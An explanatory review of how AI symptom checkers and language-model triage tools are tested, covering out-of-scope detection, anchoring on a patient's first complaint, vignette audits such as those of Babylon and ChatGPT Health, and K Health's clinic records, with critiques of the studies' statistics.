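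| Positive cases | Uncovered cases missed in the test | Covered cases needlessly escalated in the test | Missed per 1,000 patients | Needlessly escalated per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 47 of 937 | 732 of 1,192 | 10 | 491 |
| Covered | 575 of 937 | 60 of 1,192 | 123 | 40 |

Both rows may roughly describe the same detector at different cut-offs. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83% would give a false positive rate of about 62% on either reading. A clinic could then miss very few uncovered patients but needlessly review most of the covered ones, or needlessly review few covered patients but miss well over half of the uncovered ones. Most clinics would want a cut-off in between, but moving it to reduce one kind of error would increase the other.

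The results by level of risk are more encouraging. Dermatologists graded each test condition by the worst that could happen without treatment, and the best detector did better on high-risk conditions (AUROC 89.2%) than on medium-risk (81.4%) or low-risk ones (83.3%). But the high-risk group had only 64 cases. Melanoma and the two other common skin cancers were on the covered list, so the test did not include them as out-of-scope cases, although they are the look-alikes that a skin model with a shorter list would most need to catch.

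Guha Roy and colleagues also scored the detector by the consequences of its mistakes. They gave a 1-point penalty for a wrong diagnosis of a covered condition or any diagnosis of an uncovered one, and a half-point penalty for a needless escalation. The cut-off with the lowest penalty detected 92% of the uncovered cases. A dermatologist checked these values, but under them missing a rare cancer gets the same penalty as mistaking acne for an infected hair follicle.

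With these values, and assuming 76% of the diagnoses for the remaining covered patients are right, the cautious setting in the table above gives about 329 penalty points for the 1,000 patients and the permissive one 323. The totals are close even though the permissive setting misses 113 more uncovered patients. If each missed patient added 10 points instead of 1, the totals would be 419 and 1,428. Sending all 1,000 to a dermatologist would give 400, less than either. A detector of this quality can therefore save work safely only if a missed case does little more harm than an ordinary error.

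### When two language models agree

A clinic can use two language models as a detector by accepting their answer when they agree and sending the patient to a clinician when they don't. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages patients sent to a medical website. The models chose among self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. They were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

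The five pairs of models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages. When they agreed, their reliability depended heavily on which answer they agreed on.

| Answer on which both models agreed | Share correct, by pair |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine visit | 54–63% |
| Review within 24 to 48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

The figure for urgent review is low mostly because the models over-triaged, assigning it to many patients who needed less urgent care. Over-triage would take up clinicians' time but do little direct harm. Missed emergencies are more serious. Llama 3.1 8B classified 11 of the 26 emergencies correctly and assigned the other 15 to urgent review, where patients could wait up to two days. With only 26 emergencies, the true detection rate could be from about 23% to 62%.

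Agreement on self-care is the most useful result because it would let a clinic answer some patients without a review. The most accurate pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed on self-care for 47 of the 300 messages and was wrong about one. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be about 10%. Two researchers who were not clinicians set the correct answers, starting from another Claude model's labels and changing 38% of them. The detector's value is also limited because it would remove the need for review in only about one message in six.

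Agreement between the models is strong evidence that an answer is right only if they make different mistakes. The paper's counts show that Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on about 47% of the messages and Llama on about 51%. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they would be right in about 73% of the cases where they agreed. They were right in 57% of those cases, so they often made the same mistake.

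Larger models share mistakes as well. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave emergency-department conversations to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other more than with the correct urgency. Language models learn from much the same text, whereas Guha Roy and colleagues chose their five networks partly because they had learned from different pictures. For a useful second opinion, a developer might do better to pair a language model with fixed rules than with another language model.

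### Asking a language model whether it is sure

A language model can also signal uncertainty, for instance by choosing the answer "I can't tell from this information". Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (*Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026) tested this with medical exam questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete details a doctor would need to answer the questions, and in some versions they added an option to abstain.

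Adding the option to abstain generally raised the models' uncertainty more than deleting the details did. This is worrying for triage, where a model should react to the missing information itself. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often in reasoning mode. The lesson for developers is to always include "escalate" among the permitted answers, since a model that must choose a level of care can't abstain.

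The team also had people judge a sample of the shortened questions. The judges thought abstaining was right for 78% of them, but the model abstained on only 13% of those, far too few. When it did abstain, it was right 71% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the model rarely abstains needlessly, but abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so the figures give no evidence that it picked the right questions. The sample was probably also very small, because the percentages exactly fit a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstaining and the model abstained on 7, 5 of them correctly.

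In a free conversation, unlike an exam with fixed options and a single correct answer, it can be unclear whether a model has abstained. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a reply that two language models, acting as judges, read as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician read the same reply as putting off the decision, and thought the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation. In another case, the clinician approved of waiting because it would take time for the illness to become apparent. The sample was small and deliberately selected, so it cannot be used to estimate rates, but it suggests that software should record an escalation in a separate field rather than infer it from hedged wording.

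A developer can calculate a model's uncertainty from its scores instead of asking the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested four language models on plausible complaints, such as migraine and stomach trouble, that belonged to none of six permitted classes. Ideally, a model would spread its probability evenly across the six classes, which gives an uncertainty of 2.58 bits, while complete certainty gives 0. The models' own scores gave 1.0 to 2.1 bits. A calibration method based on how similar texts are in meaning raised this to about 2.5 bits.

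That is close to ideal, but the test complaints were unrelated to the six classes, so they were more like the broken toe than the melanoma. A high score on uncovered cases is also useful only if covered cases score much lower, because otherwise the system would escalate nearly everyone.

### Anchoring on the first complaint

All these detectors depend on the information they receive, and a patient's opening words can outweigh everything that follows. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a case that clinicians confirmed was a triage mistake. A patient taking medication for ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, described chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were "very consistent with anxiety" and mentioned the heart disease as something to check, but did not put urgent safety advice first.

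Srirag and colleagues measured this effect, which psychologists call anchoring. They used 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients, based on real emergency-department records, and 50 that clinicians wrote. Each model had to choose one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points. The team scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger errors counting more.

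With the complete written record, the six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In the conversations they scored lower at every point, and their scores hardly improved after the first four turns. Deleting those opening turns changed the scores at every later point, by up to 0.21 at the first of these points. Deleting later parts made almost no difference. When the team moved the opening turns to the end, the final scores recovered, so the models seem to give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears.

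The later turns of the simulated conversations contained useful information. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the conversations and scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. Both the clinicians and the models could wait for more of the conversation before deciding. The clinicians tended to wait until late, but most models decided within the first half of what followed the main complaint.

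Anchoring is a particular danger for a narrow system that decides scope at intake. The system accepts Joan because of her cough. If she mentions ten questions later that her calf is sore, the system should reconsider whether she is in scope, but a model that still gives most weight to "cough" will probably keep her in. Anchoring could also cause needless escalation, as when a patient opens with "chest pain" and later explains that she pulled a muscle lifting a box.

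Asking more questions helps only if the answers change the decision. Srirag and colleagues found that the models could pick out important facts from the later turns. Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags in each of the most urgent simulated cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet as the conversation went on, the four models whose probabilities the team could inspect assigned less and less probability to the correct triage level. By the end, it had fallen to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

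The team also tried the models' built-in reasoning modes, a prompt that set out a step-by-step plan, and a vote over five answers from the same model, but these did not solve the problem. Two small models improved slightly and the other four did worse. The results may not fully apply to current primary-care systems, because stronger models have come out since and urgency in an emergency department depends partly on how many tests a patient will need, which matters less in primary care. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a longer interview makes a system safer.

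Since the models found the red flags but failed to use them, a safer design would have the language model list the findings and let fixed rules decide what follows. ALLMTS works this way. It still selects a guideline mainly by the patient's most pressing complaint, which could bring back the anchoring. However, a "yes" to some of its questions leads to a more suitable guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues are also developing a version that can mark a finding as unknown and then ask the caller about it or pass the case to a nurse. They have not yet reported how well it works.

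In Joan's case, such a system would record calf pain as unknown after she typed "cough", then ask whether her calf hurt. Her "yes" would trigger a rule that sends anyone with a cough and a painful calf to a clinician, however likely bronchitis seemed. Somebody has to write that rule and decide which unknown findings to ask about, because a patient won't answer hundreds of questions.

Developers can test for anchoring before any patient uses the system. They can take a written case with a red flag in the opening message, move the red flag to the tenth answer, and check whether the system still escalates. They can also reword the message without changing its medical content and check that the advice stays the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models change their recommendations after such rewording.

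## Tests with written cases and with volunteers playing patients

Written cases are also the usual way to test a finished product. In a vignette audit, somebody enters the cases into an app. A team then counts how often the advice matches the level of care doctors agreed on, and how often it is too cautious or not cautious enough.

In 2015, Semigran and colleagues at Harvard Medical School ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers, a design that later studies followed. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of 770 evaluations, and their accuracy differed widely between common and rare conditions, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. They listed it among their first 20 suggestions in 58%, according to KFF Health News' *The App Will See You Now*. The checkers recommended the right level of care in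 80% of emergencies, 55% of cases that needed a non-urgent visit and 33% of cases suited to self-care, and one checker recommended emergency care for every case.

An app may ask something the vignette doesn't answer. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, which reused the 45 cases, two physicians therefore first added details that they expected the apps to ask about. Results also depend on who enters the cases. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, had two students enter the same cases into 12 symptom checkers. The share of safe advice was 84% in one student's results and 92% in the other's.

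### Babylon's claims

Babylon, the British company behind babylon check, used a more realistic set-up in 2016. Middleton and colleagues hired actors to act out 102 vignettes in mock consultations with doctors and nurses and then to use the app themselves. The app's triage matched the agreed level of care in 88.2% of cases, and the nurses' triage did in 73.5%. The report gives both 75.5% and 77.5% for the doctors. Babylon described the app's outcomes as clinically safe in 100% of cases.

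That figure is weaker than it looks. In two cases the app's advice was less urgent than the agreed answer, and reviewers then judged it medically reasonable. The published detection rates also imply that only 17 of the 102 cases were emergencies, and an app that catches all 17 could still have a true miss rate of about 16%. A Babylon employee who had not worked on the app wrote the vignettes, but people inside a company tend to know roughly what its product can handle.

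In 2018 Babylon claimed that a newer system performed as well as doctors. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) replied in a letter to *The Lancet* that the evidence was unconvincing. Doctors had entered the cases, although the product was for patients. The comparison group had only seven doctors, and one weak performer skewed the result in the software's favour.

### How the mix of cases sets the score

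Kopka's team suspected that cases written by clinicians misrepresent the people who use symptom checkers. They drew 45 new cases from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors, and matched the mix of symptoms to what users typically enter. The symptom checkers were right in 67.8% of the Reddit cases, compared with 48.9% of Semigran's cases. Drugs.com fell from first to seventh in the ranking, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first.

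Much of the gain probably comes from the mix of urgency levels. The published percentages fit a Reddit set with 2 emergencies, 30 cases for a non-urgent visit and 13 for self-care, whereas Semigran's set has 15 of each. An app that told everybody to see a doctor within a week would score 67% on the Reddit cases and 33% on Semigran's. The five language models in the study came close to doing that, getting 95% of the non-urgent cases right but only 6% of the self-care cases, for a total of 67.6%.

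Other tests include a high proportion of emergencies. Half of the 50 cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would be right 50% of the time. The models' 89% accuracy has to be compared with that baseline.

A realistic set of cases gives a fair estimate of how an app would perform for its users in an ordinary week, but with only two emergencies in the set, it gives almost no information about how safely the app handles emergencies. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that rare and atypical cases may be missing from their set.

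### Fifty common presentations

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, Delshad, Dontaraju and Chengat (2021) tested MayaMD, a triage app whose library includes more than 7,000 diagnoses. They used 50 vignettes selected from the most common presentations in emergency, urgent and primary care. The app's advice matched one set of clinicians' answers in 46 cases and another set in 44. Because the test used only common presentations, it may not show how well the app handles the rest of its library.

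Of the app's 46 matches, 24 were guaranteed, because the "correct" answer in those cases was the one on which the app and two clinicians had already agreed. In the other 26 cases, six emergency physicians discussed each case and settled on an answer, and the app matched them 22 times (85%). The two sets of answers also differ in eight of the 50 cases, so no app could have scored 100% on both. Both sets label 18 cases as emergencies, and the app caught 17 of them. With so few emergencies, its true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

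The app could still have scored 46 out of 50 even if it gave bad advice for every condition outside the 167 most common ones in the Australian survey, because the test took its cases from the common presentations. The less common conditions make up 15% of primary-care problems. Drawing the cases at random from all visits would help only a little, since 50 cases would include seven or eight of the less common problems, most of them harmless. The chance that 50 random patients with back pain include even one with cauda equina syndrome is under 1%, so a developer has to look for such cases deliberately.

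The MayaMD vignettes also had no fixed diagnosis, so the test measured whether the app agreed with doctors who had read the same few sentences. If Joan's story were one of the vignettes, the doctors would read about a 58-year-old with a nine-day cough and probably choose self-care or a routine visit. An app that gave the same advice would get full marks even though Joan had a clot in her lung.

To test how a triage tool handles hidden disease, a team has to start from a confirmed diagnosis and reconstruct what the patient reported beforehand. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* comes closer to this, using vignettes from real cases reported to the authorities for incorrect triage. The symptom checker chose the right level of care in 91% of them, and its advice was safe in 94%. These results are encouraging, but the cases that humans triaged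 incorrectly may not be the ones that software would get wrong.

### Scoring the cases an app refuses

An app with a narrow scope will give no answer for some test cases, and how a team counts those cases can greatly affect its score. Gilbert and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened in the Ada-led comparison of eight apps described earlier. Medical Device Network reported that Babylon suggested a condition in 51.5% of cases and Symptomate in 61.5%. The last column of the table divides the number of correct answers by the number of cases in which the app suggested a condition.

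| App | Cases with a suggestion | Correct condition in top three, all cases | Correct condition in top three, cases with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99% | 71% | 71% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32% | 62% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |

Babylon scores far below Ada if refusals count as wrong answers, but fairly close to it if they are excluded. Counting refusals as wrong is unfair to an app that recognises its limits and sends the patient to a doctor, while excluding them lets an app raise its score by refusing every difficult case.

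Refusals by a triage app should be scored by what happens to the patient next. Suppose an app accepts 60 of 100 test cases. The full set includes ten emergencies, and the app accepts four of them and catches all four, so its safety score on accepted cases is 100%. If the refusal screen connects the other 40 people to a nurse, the remaining six emergencies still have a good chance of being caught, and the clinic pays for 40 nurse calls. If the screen only shows a message that the app can't help, the app has caught four emergencies out of ten. Developers should therefore publish the share of cases refused and the number of emergencies among them, along with the error rate for accepted cases.

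### The audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. It ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms or raised a false alarm. This produced 960 responses.

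Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct level of care for each vignette. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The table shows the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct level of care | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
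| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The tool under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, or 52%, which became the headline figure. All 64 responses were about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, and 28 of the 33 misses were about asthma. The tool missed none of the emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so its miss rate across all six illnesses was 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool fails real users, because the team did not sample the illnesses from users' emergencies.

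The pattern of errors is more useful than the rate. The tool caught emergencies that were obvious from the start but missed an asthma case that was dangerous because it was likely to get worse. The man had used his inhaler four times without relief. The tool noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this because he could still speak in full sentences. Asthma is common, and most narrow models would cover it, as Joan's app does, so a developer who worries only about uncovered diseases could overlook the severe form of a covered one.

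Over-triage was also frequent. Without test results, the tool sent 95% of the stay-at-home cases to a doctor, mostly for a scheduled visit. With test results, it sent 34%. Few people at home have a recent blood count, so the 95% figure is closer to what they would experience, and a clinic that used such a tool to reduce visits would see a smaller reduction than it hoped for.

False reassurance or alarm from friends and relatives changed the advice only in cases with two acceptable answers. The share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, and nearly all of the shifted answers were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the data do not rule out a difference in under-triage of up to 14 percentage points between Black and white patients.

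The tool's suicide safeguard, a crisis-line banner meant to appear when a user describes suicidal thoughts, was erratic. Developers often rely on such safeguards to catch what the model misses. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included irrelevant, normal blood results. Ten of 14 suicide vignettes never triggered the banner.

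In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies across 112 vignettes and reported high confidence each time. A system that handed over only low-confidence cases would have passed none of the 23 to a clinician.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health the way the audit did. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the tool is meant for conversations in which the user can answer follow-up questions, whereas the audit used one recommendation based on one message (*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). The company added that the tool was still open to only a limited number of users.

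Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team, which included Coiera, one of Babylon's critics in 2018, tested six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the audit's 60 vignettes in the versions without the added friends and obstacles. With the original prompt, 81.8% of the answers were acceptable overall, barely better than the 80.0% ChatGPT Health had scored on the same versions.

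The team then rewrote the cases in a patient's words and compared free-text answers with single-letter ones. The table shows how many of 12 responses to each emergency advised going to the emergency department at once. Two language models classified the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

| Emergency | Original prompt, letter answer | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, letter answer |
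|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with blood results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage across all four | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every free answer that fell short still advised care within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day. Many of these answers were conditional. For ketoacidosis without blood results, for example, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones and go to hospital if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of free answers made escalation depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends largely on the format of the test.

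They are right that 52% is not a stable property of these models. But conditional advice protects only a patient who understands it, can do the check and acts on the result. A clinic's software also has to turn the answer into an action, and two judges could not agree on whether some of these answers meant "emergency". Requiring models to choose a separate level of care from a fixed list would have resolved this for ketoacidosis, but it doesn't work for every case. With a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the emergency option in none of the 25 lettered-choice answers, so developers need to test the exact format they will use.

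Results for the symptoms-only asthma case were poor in every format, and the dispute over this case is partly about medicine. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think this patient had to go to the emergency department. According to the audit, no experienced clinician would delay.

The retest did not include ChatGPT Health, which ran on the small model GPT-5-mini at the time of the audit. The retest also used only one version of each vignette, while the audit used 16. On the same four versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency, so the 17% should be compared with 25%, a figure based on only four responses.

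### When the right answer depends on local costs

Doctors can also disagree about a case because their health services differ. The Nigerian benchmark IyawoBench v2.0 accounts for this in its scoring. Gabriel and Olawuyi generated its 200 fever cases from statistics on 1,200 visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State. The cases cover eight illnesses, from uncomplicated malaria to meningitis. The table shows how three models handled them, calculated from the published rates.

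| Patients and decision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emergencies: referred immediately | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 60 same-day referrals: referred immediately | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| 60 same-day referrals: kept at the centre | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| 40 mild cases: kept at the centre | 21 | 31 | 38 |

Claude sends too many people to hospital, and Llama 3.3 70B keeps a third of the same-day patients at a centre that can't treat them properly. Which error is worse depends on how far away the hospital is and whether it has beds, so the benchmark scores each model under three sets of penalties. Referring everybody scores best when missed emergencies carry the heaviest penalty, and Llama 3.1 8B scores best when hospitals are nearly full.

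In the third, "balanced" setting, keeping an emergency patient at the centre costs 20 points and referring them later that day costs 8. Keeping a same-day patient costs 5, and a needless immediate referral costs 2 or 3. The paper's averages for this setting don't fit its own cost table, as noted earlier. It puts Llama 3.3 70B just ahead of Claude, but with the stated costs the numbers above give Claude 0.71 to 0.90 points per case, Llama 3.3 70B 0.91 to 1.00 and Llama 3.1 8B about 3.8, so Claude should have come first. (The ranges depend on how urgently each model referred the mild cases.)

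Setting the costs locally is still a good idea, and a clinic can do it with its own numbers. But every patient in the benchmark has one of the eight illnesses, so it does not test how a model handles cases outside its scope, such as a fever caused by another illness.

### When volunteers describe the case

In most of these tests, the software received the whole case at once, in orderly sentences. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the software with members of the public relaying the cases. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command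 R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

When given the full text, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and better at naming relevant conditions.

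In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and another 34 or more because the participant did not take it up. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

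A triage system can avoid much of that second loss by referring patients automatically. For example, if the software detects signs of a possible clot, it can put the patient in a nurse's queue without waiting for the patient to choose "clot" from a list.

Information lost between the participant and the model is harder to avoid. Bean's team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. At best, the model had enough information in 21 of 30 conversations, or 70%. At that rate, a model that is right 95% of the time with full information would be right in about 67% of conversations, close to the 69% observed. The sample is small, but it suggests that missing facts explain most of the drop. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a bleed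 around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants left out some relevant facts even though they had them in writing. Such omissions are a problem for a narrow system, because the detail that puts a patient out of scope often seems irrelevant. One of the ten scenarios was a pulmonary embolism, which is Joan's condition, and Joan has no written case to remind her to mention her calf. In a commentary on both 2026 studies, the family physician Kenny Lin (*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*) concludes that chatbots have to get much better at asking for facts that patients don't know are relevant.

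The models in the experiment date from 2024, and current ones probably ask better questions, but only a new experiment with people can show whether people now do better with them. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57% of cases, well above the rate for real participants, and their results for individual scenarios barely predicted the human ones. Many of the tests described in earlier sections used simulated patients like these.

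### From test cases to patients

The Mount Sinai team argues that its audit was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave things out. The British experiment supports this, but in the audit's own ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health did worse when it also had the blood results. Extra facts can mislead a model, so its score on complete cases is not a reliable upper limit on its performance with real users. The score is not a lower limit either, because although the model can ask questions in a real conversation, the patient may not answer them well.

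Volunteers differ from patients in ways that could make the results better or worse. They don't feel the pain they describe, and a participant earning £2.25 has little reason to keep going until the answer makes sense. But they also aren't frightened or confused by illness, and they have a written description of their symptoms. Bean's scenarios covered mostly common conditions with familiar symptoms, so results for rare ones could be worse.

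A written test is most informative when a system fails it. If an app misses a heart attack that the vignette describes in full, the developer can fix the fault before it affects a patient. Passing shows only that the app can handle those cases in that format. Vignettes cannot measure how often such patients turn up, whether they follow the advice, or whether a nurse reaches them in time.

Developers can still make the tests much closer to practice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations in which the patient's answers follow a fixed script, so that a model can ask questions without a second model improvising the replies. For a narrow system, the patient should mention the detail that puts them out of scope only when asked about it. Joan would start with "I've had a cough for nine days" and mention her sore calf only in reply to a question about her legs. An app that never asked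 about them would fail the test, even if its advice about coughs was sensible.

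## Records and trials from working clinics

Unlike written tests, working clinics can supply real patients and records of what clinicians decided about them. K Health, whose software interviews patients before a virtual visit, has published two studies of its own records. These studies are the most direct evidence on a system with a fixed list of common conditions.

### K Health's 102,059 visits

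The first study, which Zeltzer and colleagues published in 2023, covers October 2022 to January 2023. In those four months, 586,819 people began the interview, 490,705 finished it and 117,795 then saw a clinician. The software gave the clinician a list of up to five likely diagnoses, usually two or three, drawn from its 156 conditions. The clinician then questioned the patient by text or video and recorded a diagnosis. In 84.2% of the visits analysed, that diagnosis was on the software's list, and in 60.9% it was listed first.

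The analysis leaves out 15,736 of the visits, or 13%. In 9,946 of them, the clinician had recorded a symptom such as painful urination, a vague label such as "bacterial infection, unspecified", or an administrative task such as a repeat prescription. The other 5,790 had more than one recorded diagnosis. The team excluded both groups because neither had a single diagnosis to compare with the list. But the patients who are hardest for a narrow system are probably in these groups, which include people whose illness the clinician could not name and people with a second condition alongside a common one. In the worst case, if every excluded visit counted as a disagreement, the rate would fall from 84.2% to 73.0%, though the administrative visits had no diagnosis to disagree about.

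Agreement was at least 95% for 35 diagnoses, which made up 47% of visits, and at least 90% for 57 diagnoses, which made up 69%. Because these are minimum rates, agreement in the remaining 31% of visits was at most 64%. Excluding dental infection, which fell just short of 90%, lowers that limit to 56%. Agreement was also low for some common conditions, including acute bronchitis (41.7%) and asthma (32.9%), two of the three conditions that Joan's app suggested for her cough.

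A developer can't use agreement by diagnosis to decide which patients to accept, because nobody knows the diagnosis when the patient opens the app. Agreement by symptom is more useful for this. The table shows the five most common complaints.

| Patient's complaint | Visits | Clinician's diagnosis on the list | Clinician's diagnosis first on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning with urination | 11,065 | 95.9% | 91.4% |
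| Nasal congestion | 6,346 | 92.1% | 54.1% |
| Dental pain | 6,703 | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Sore throat | 7,377 | 88.1% | 39.1% |
| Cough | 8,574 | 82.1% | 51.0% |

Agreement was only 49.3% for rashes and 21.0% for mouth sores. Based on these figures, a clinic might let the software handle urinary complaints and send every rash to a clinician. Cough is harder to assign, because the list usually included the clinician's diagnosis but omitted it in about 1,500 visits.

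A high average can also hide errors on a dangerous condition that resembles a common one. Burning with urination usually means a bladder infection, but sometimes the infection has reached the kidneys and needs prompter treatment. Agreement for bladder infections was 98.9%. Early in the study, however, clinicians diagnosed a kidney infection in 219 visits by women, and the software had left it off the list in about 22 of them. In November 2022, K Health retrained the model for six genitourinary conditions on visits from its own clinic. The software then left kidney infection off the list in about 10 of 349 visits with that diagnosis. Average agreement for the six conditions rose only from 96.6% to 98.0%, because bladder infections dominate the average.

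### Agreement and accuracy

Clinicians could see the software's list when they chose a diagnosis, so the systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* treats the 84.2% as a measure of agreement, not an unbiased measure of accuracy.

Zeltzer and colleagues tested for this bias by giving three other clinicians the interviews from 220 randomly chosen visits, without the software's suggestions. At least two of the three chose the same diagnosis in 201 visits, and the software's list included that diagnosis every time. The software ranked it first in 64% of these visits, and the treating clinician chose it in 68%. The three reviewers chose diagnoses from the list about as often as the treating clinicians had, so the treating clinicians probably weren't just copying it.

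The check is weaker as evidence that the software recognises unusual illness. The three clinicians read only the answers to the software's questions, so they could not have learned about a sore calf if no question covered it. Each clinician chose a diagnosis that was not on the list in 10% to 18% of visits, but no two ever agreed on an unlisted diagnosis. In another 19 visits, all three chose different diagnoses, and these visits were excluded from the comparison. They may well have included patients with uncommon conditions.

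The software's list lacked the clinician's diagnosis in 16,083 visits, sometimes because the software failed to suggest a condition it covered and sometimes because the condition was outside its scope. The published totals don't separate the two, so they show only that at most 15.8% of the analysed visits were out of scope. A clinician could correct the list for these patients, but not for the 372,910 people who finished the interview and went no further. If their lists were as accurate as those in the study, about 59,000 of them left without seeing the diagnosis a clinician would have made, though most of them probably had something mild.

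K Health paid for the study, and seven of its eight authors had received pay from the company and held its stock or options. The patients were healthier than those of most family doctors, with an average age of 36 and an average of 0.5 long-term conditions.

### From 1,023 visits to 461 at Cedars-Sinai

In the second study, from 2025, Zeltzer and colleagues judged the quality of the software's advice as well as its diagnoses. They began with all 1,023 acute visits that adults made to Cedars-Sinai Connect between 12 June and 14 July 2024, then excluded more than half.

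| Reason for exclusion | Visits excluded | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| (All acute visits) | – | 1,023 |
| Symptoms outside the five chosen groups | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records, mostly for technical reasons | 94 | 639 |
| Software withheld its advice | 133 | 506 |
| Clinician was not a physician | 45 | 461 |

The software withheld its advice in 21% of the visits that had a chosen symptom and a complete record. It did so when its prediction of whether the patient needed the emergency department was uncertain, which the paper calls "low confidence". An unfamiliar illness alone would not trigger this. Joan's answers sounded mild, so she would have been among the 506 patients who got advice.

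The study did not rate the physicians' decisions in the 133 visits where the software withheld its advice, so it does not show whether physicians did well in those visits. A system that hands over its difficult cases relies on physicians handling them well. The study also did not rate the 290 visits for other symptoms. Its results therefore apply only to patients whose complaints the software was known to handle well and whose urgency it classed as clear.

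Four experienced physicians rated the advice. They reviewed all 199 visits in which the software and the treating physician differed on diagnosis or treatment, and 85 of the 262 in which the two agreed. The team then weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | Software's advice | Physician's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
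| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

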